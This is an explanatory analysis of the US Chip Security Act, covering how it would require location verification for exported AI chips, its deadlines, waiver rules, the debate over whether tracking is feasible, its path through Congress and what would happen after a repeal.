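Designers can still keep a chip's score just below a threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, a reduced version of its Hopper chips for China, with a score of 2,368, just under another of the limits in the 2023 rules. Commerce could also exempt a whole generation of chips by raising the thresholds, without asking Congress. The June version of the bill requires Commerce to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-center products. The bill doesn't cover ordinary processors, network switches or gaming cards, although Nvidia's fastest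 gaming cards also score above 4,800.

The duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up there, so the bill would cover at most the other 28%. An American data center that replaced its H100s with Rubin chips would have no duty before or after. Nvidia might still ship the same firmware to everyone, because maintaining separate versions costs money, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

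The rule would not generally cover chips already abroad, but a resale could bring them under it as an in-country transfer, which US export law defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia imported 1,000 H100s in 2024. In 2028, with the rule in force, it imports 400 Rubin chips and sells 300 of its H100s to another Malaysian company. The rule covers the 400 new chips because they were exported and the 300 used ones because their end user changed. The other 700 H100s stay outside the rule as long as the company keeps them.

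The resold H100s could comply through audits even if they couldn't support a location check. Audits would add to the cost of a second-hand sale, so some owners might keep old chips longer or sell them without telling anyone. The June version leaves Commerce to clarify who has to comply, which matters when the designer, the exporter and the first owner no longer have any connection to the chip.

Commerce would also gain the power to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. On a literal reading, this could include chips exported before the law. Using the power would be optional, but Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

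### The deadlines and the next chips

Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and have a requirement in force within a year. It would have to assess within two years whether the mechanisms need improving, then repeat the assessment annually for three years. After each assessment it would have up to two years to require the improvements.

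The table assumes that the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, that Nvidia releases a new product every year, and that it releases a new architecture every two years after Rubin:

| Step | Latest date | Yearly products after Rubin | New architectures after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | December 2027 | 1 | 0 |
| First assessment | December 2028 | 2 | 1 |
| Improvements from the first assessment | December 2030 | 4 | 2 |
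| Last assessment | December 2031 | 5 | 2 |
| Improvements from the last assessment | December 2033 | 7 | 3 |

The first requirement would take effect while Rubin was still the current architecture. It would have to use techniques already feasible when the bill became law, so in practice it would mean audits, company statements, software or firmware. A manufacturer can add firmware to a chip partway through its sales period, so the number of chip generations matters less.

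Improvements that needed new circuits would take much longer. If a major change to an Nvidia architecture takes three years, as Petrie and Aarne report, design of the architecture due in 2030 would start in about 2027, before the first assessment was finished. A designer who waited for that assessment in December 2028 could have a new circuit ready at the end of 2031 and would probably first ship it in the 2032 architecture, more than a year after Commerce's last date for imposing the requirement. Commerce would have to tell designers what it wanted well before it made the rule, or require only what existing chips could do.

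Commerce could act before these deadlines, but Congress has loosened the timetable. According to Rehman, the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the first assessment, and it obliged Commerce to require improvements, which the later text only permits it to do. If computing capacity abroad grows 2.5-fold a year, waiting a year instead of 180 days lets about 1.6 times as much capacity build up before the rule begins.

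The wording weakened again between March and June. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The committee's text also obliged Commerce to make companies report chips that failed a check, but under the amendment the final rule "may" include such a duty.

Once the first requirement took effect, older chips' share of capacity abroad would fall, as it does with any new control. The rule would also cover some of those chips when they were resold.

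### No expiry date

The June version has no expiry date. Congress passes a new defense bill every year, but a requirement like this does not lapse at the end of the year unless the text includes an end date. It would stay in force until Congress repealed it or Commerce used one of the exceptions in it.

The purpose of the reviews would be to find ways to strengthen the mechanisms. They would cover costs, effects on performance, possible new vulnerabilities and how easily someone could defeat each method. None would cover whether the requirement should continue, and the last would be due five years after enactment. A location check that turned out to be useless might stay in force indefinitely because no official would have the job of proposing to end it.

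Commerce could end requirements early by waiving them. Each year, it would compare foreign accelerators with American ones. It could waive a requirement only if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days before the waiver.

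The waiver is meant for cases where American companies face competition from foreign chips that nobody can track. If Huawei sold chips as good as Nvidia's, Commerce could release American companies from the rule. The control would then end through an announced decision, and its supporters would have time to object.

Even without a waiver, neglect could leave the control ineffective. Commerce might approve a weak mechanism, send too few inspectors or fail to update its servers for a new generation of chips. And if foreign data centers replaced Nvidia chips with ones from a designer outside the reach of US export law, removing the old chips would end the control, just as it would without a mandate.

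### Reasons for the bill

Supporters mainly want to make existing export controls work. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would make it harder for China and other US adversaries to get advanced chips. According to a letter published by the office of Sen. Tom Cotton, who sponsored the Senate version, the concealment methods in past smuggling cases call for more modern enforcement, though "no tool is foolproof".

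The original text of the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also suggested that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A Gulf state that accepted location checks might then receive chips that the United States would otherwise refuse to send. Foreign buyers would then have a reason to want the control in the next generation of chips too.

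Research from CSET, the Georgetown center, partly backs the supporters. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher there, told Tavenner that location checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The team judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, because the signals have serious limitations.

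By those criteria, Commerce should be wary of the option that lets a company vouch for its own chips. CSET found that inventory-management tools, the most similar method it studied, fell short on security.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

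Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor and former particle physicist, gave a different account in an MIT Technology Review interview published on November 12, 2026. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

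This account relies on Foster's memory of a conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. Other evidence supports it, however. Foster had already told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia has since required foreign neoclouds to use its own monitoring software, which suggests the company thinks such monitoring is possible.

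The association may still be right that nobody has tested tracking on the scale of all exported accelerators. A system that works on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners could fail on millions, some of them held by smugglers. But an auditor with a list of serial numbers would satisfy the bill, so "infeasible" describes it poorly. The objection is stronger against a rule that requires timed signals from every chip, including resold chips from older generations.

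### Progress through Congress

Huizenga and Foster introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. That August, Huizenga drafted it as an addition to the previous year's defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), but it did not become law.

The second attempt has gone much further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill 18 to 9 on June 10, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills through a package of agreed amendments (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defense bill for reasons unrelated to the chip bills, including the Iran war. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House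 and Senate*, 2026).

In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the chip measures had become more likely to pass after allegations that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, leaders expected to release the combined bill within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law if it stays in the final text. Last year,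 though, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to have another chip measure removed from the defense bill.

The two other bills would work alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and press allied countries to do the same. If the MATCH Act slowed China's chip industry, it would also delay the arrival of foreign chips good enough to justify a waiver.

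Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before it could connect. In May 2025, Foster described a similar plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Unlike the present bill, such a law would require a control that can stop a chip from working.

### After a repeal

Repealing the Chip Security Act would end the legal duty to verify chips. Most audits and company statements would stop too, since few owners would pay for them voluntarily. For an audited chip, only the records of past audits would remain. A control that consists only of inspections can end for every chip on the same day, years before the chips wear out.

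Chips with location firmware would keep that function unless the designer removed it in an update, so the checks could resume as soon as somebody required them again.

After a repeal, existing designs would change more slowly if the mandate had led designers to add circuits. If Congress repealed such a mandate at the end of 2032, an architecture then entering its three-year design period might still reuse an added circuit and go on sale in 2035. If Nvidia sold it for four years, as it did the A100, and the last chips ran for another seven to nine, they would go out of service between 2046 and 2048. Designers could disable the circuit with firmware long before then, but an ordinary repeal would not require them to.

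Commerce would also keep its record of chip locations and users after a repeal, unless Congress ordered the record destroyed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would still let it require similar checks as a condition of an export licence. Nvidia could also keep its monitoring requirement for neoclouds, which is company policy and doesn't depend on the bill.

A licensing law like the one Foster proposes would be riskier to repeal, because installed chips might be unable to connect after the licensing body closed. Congress would have to keep that body open long enough to release the chips.
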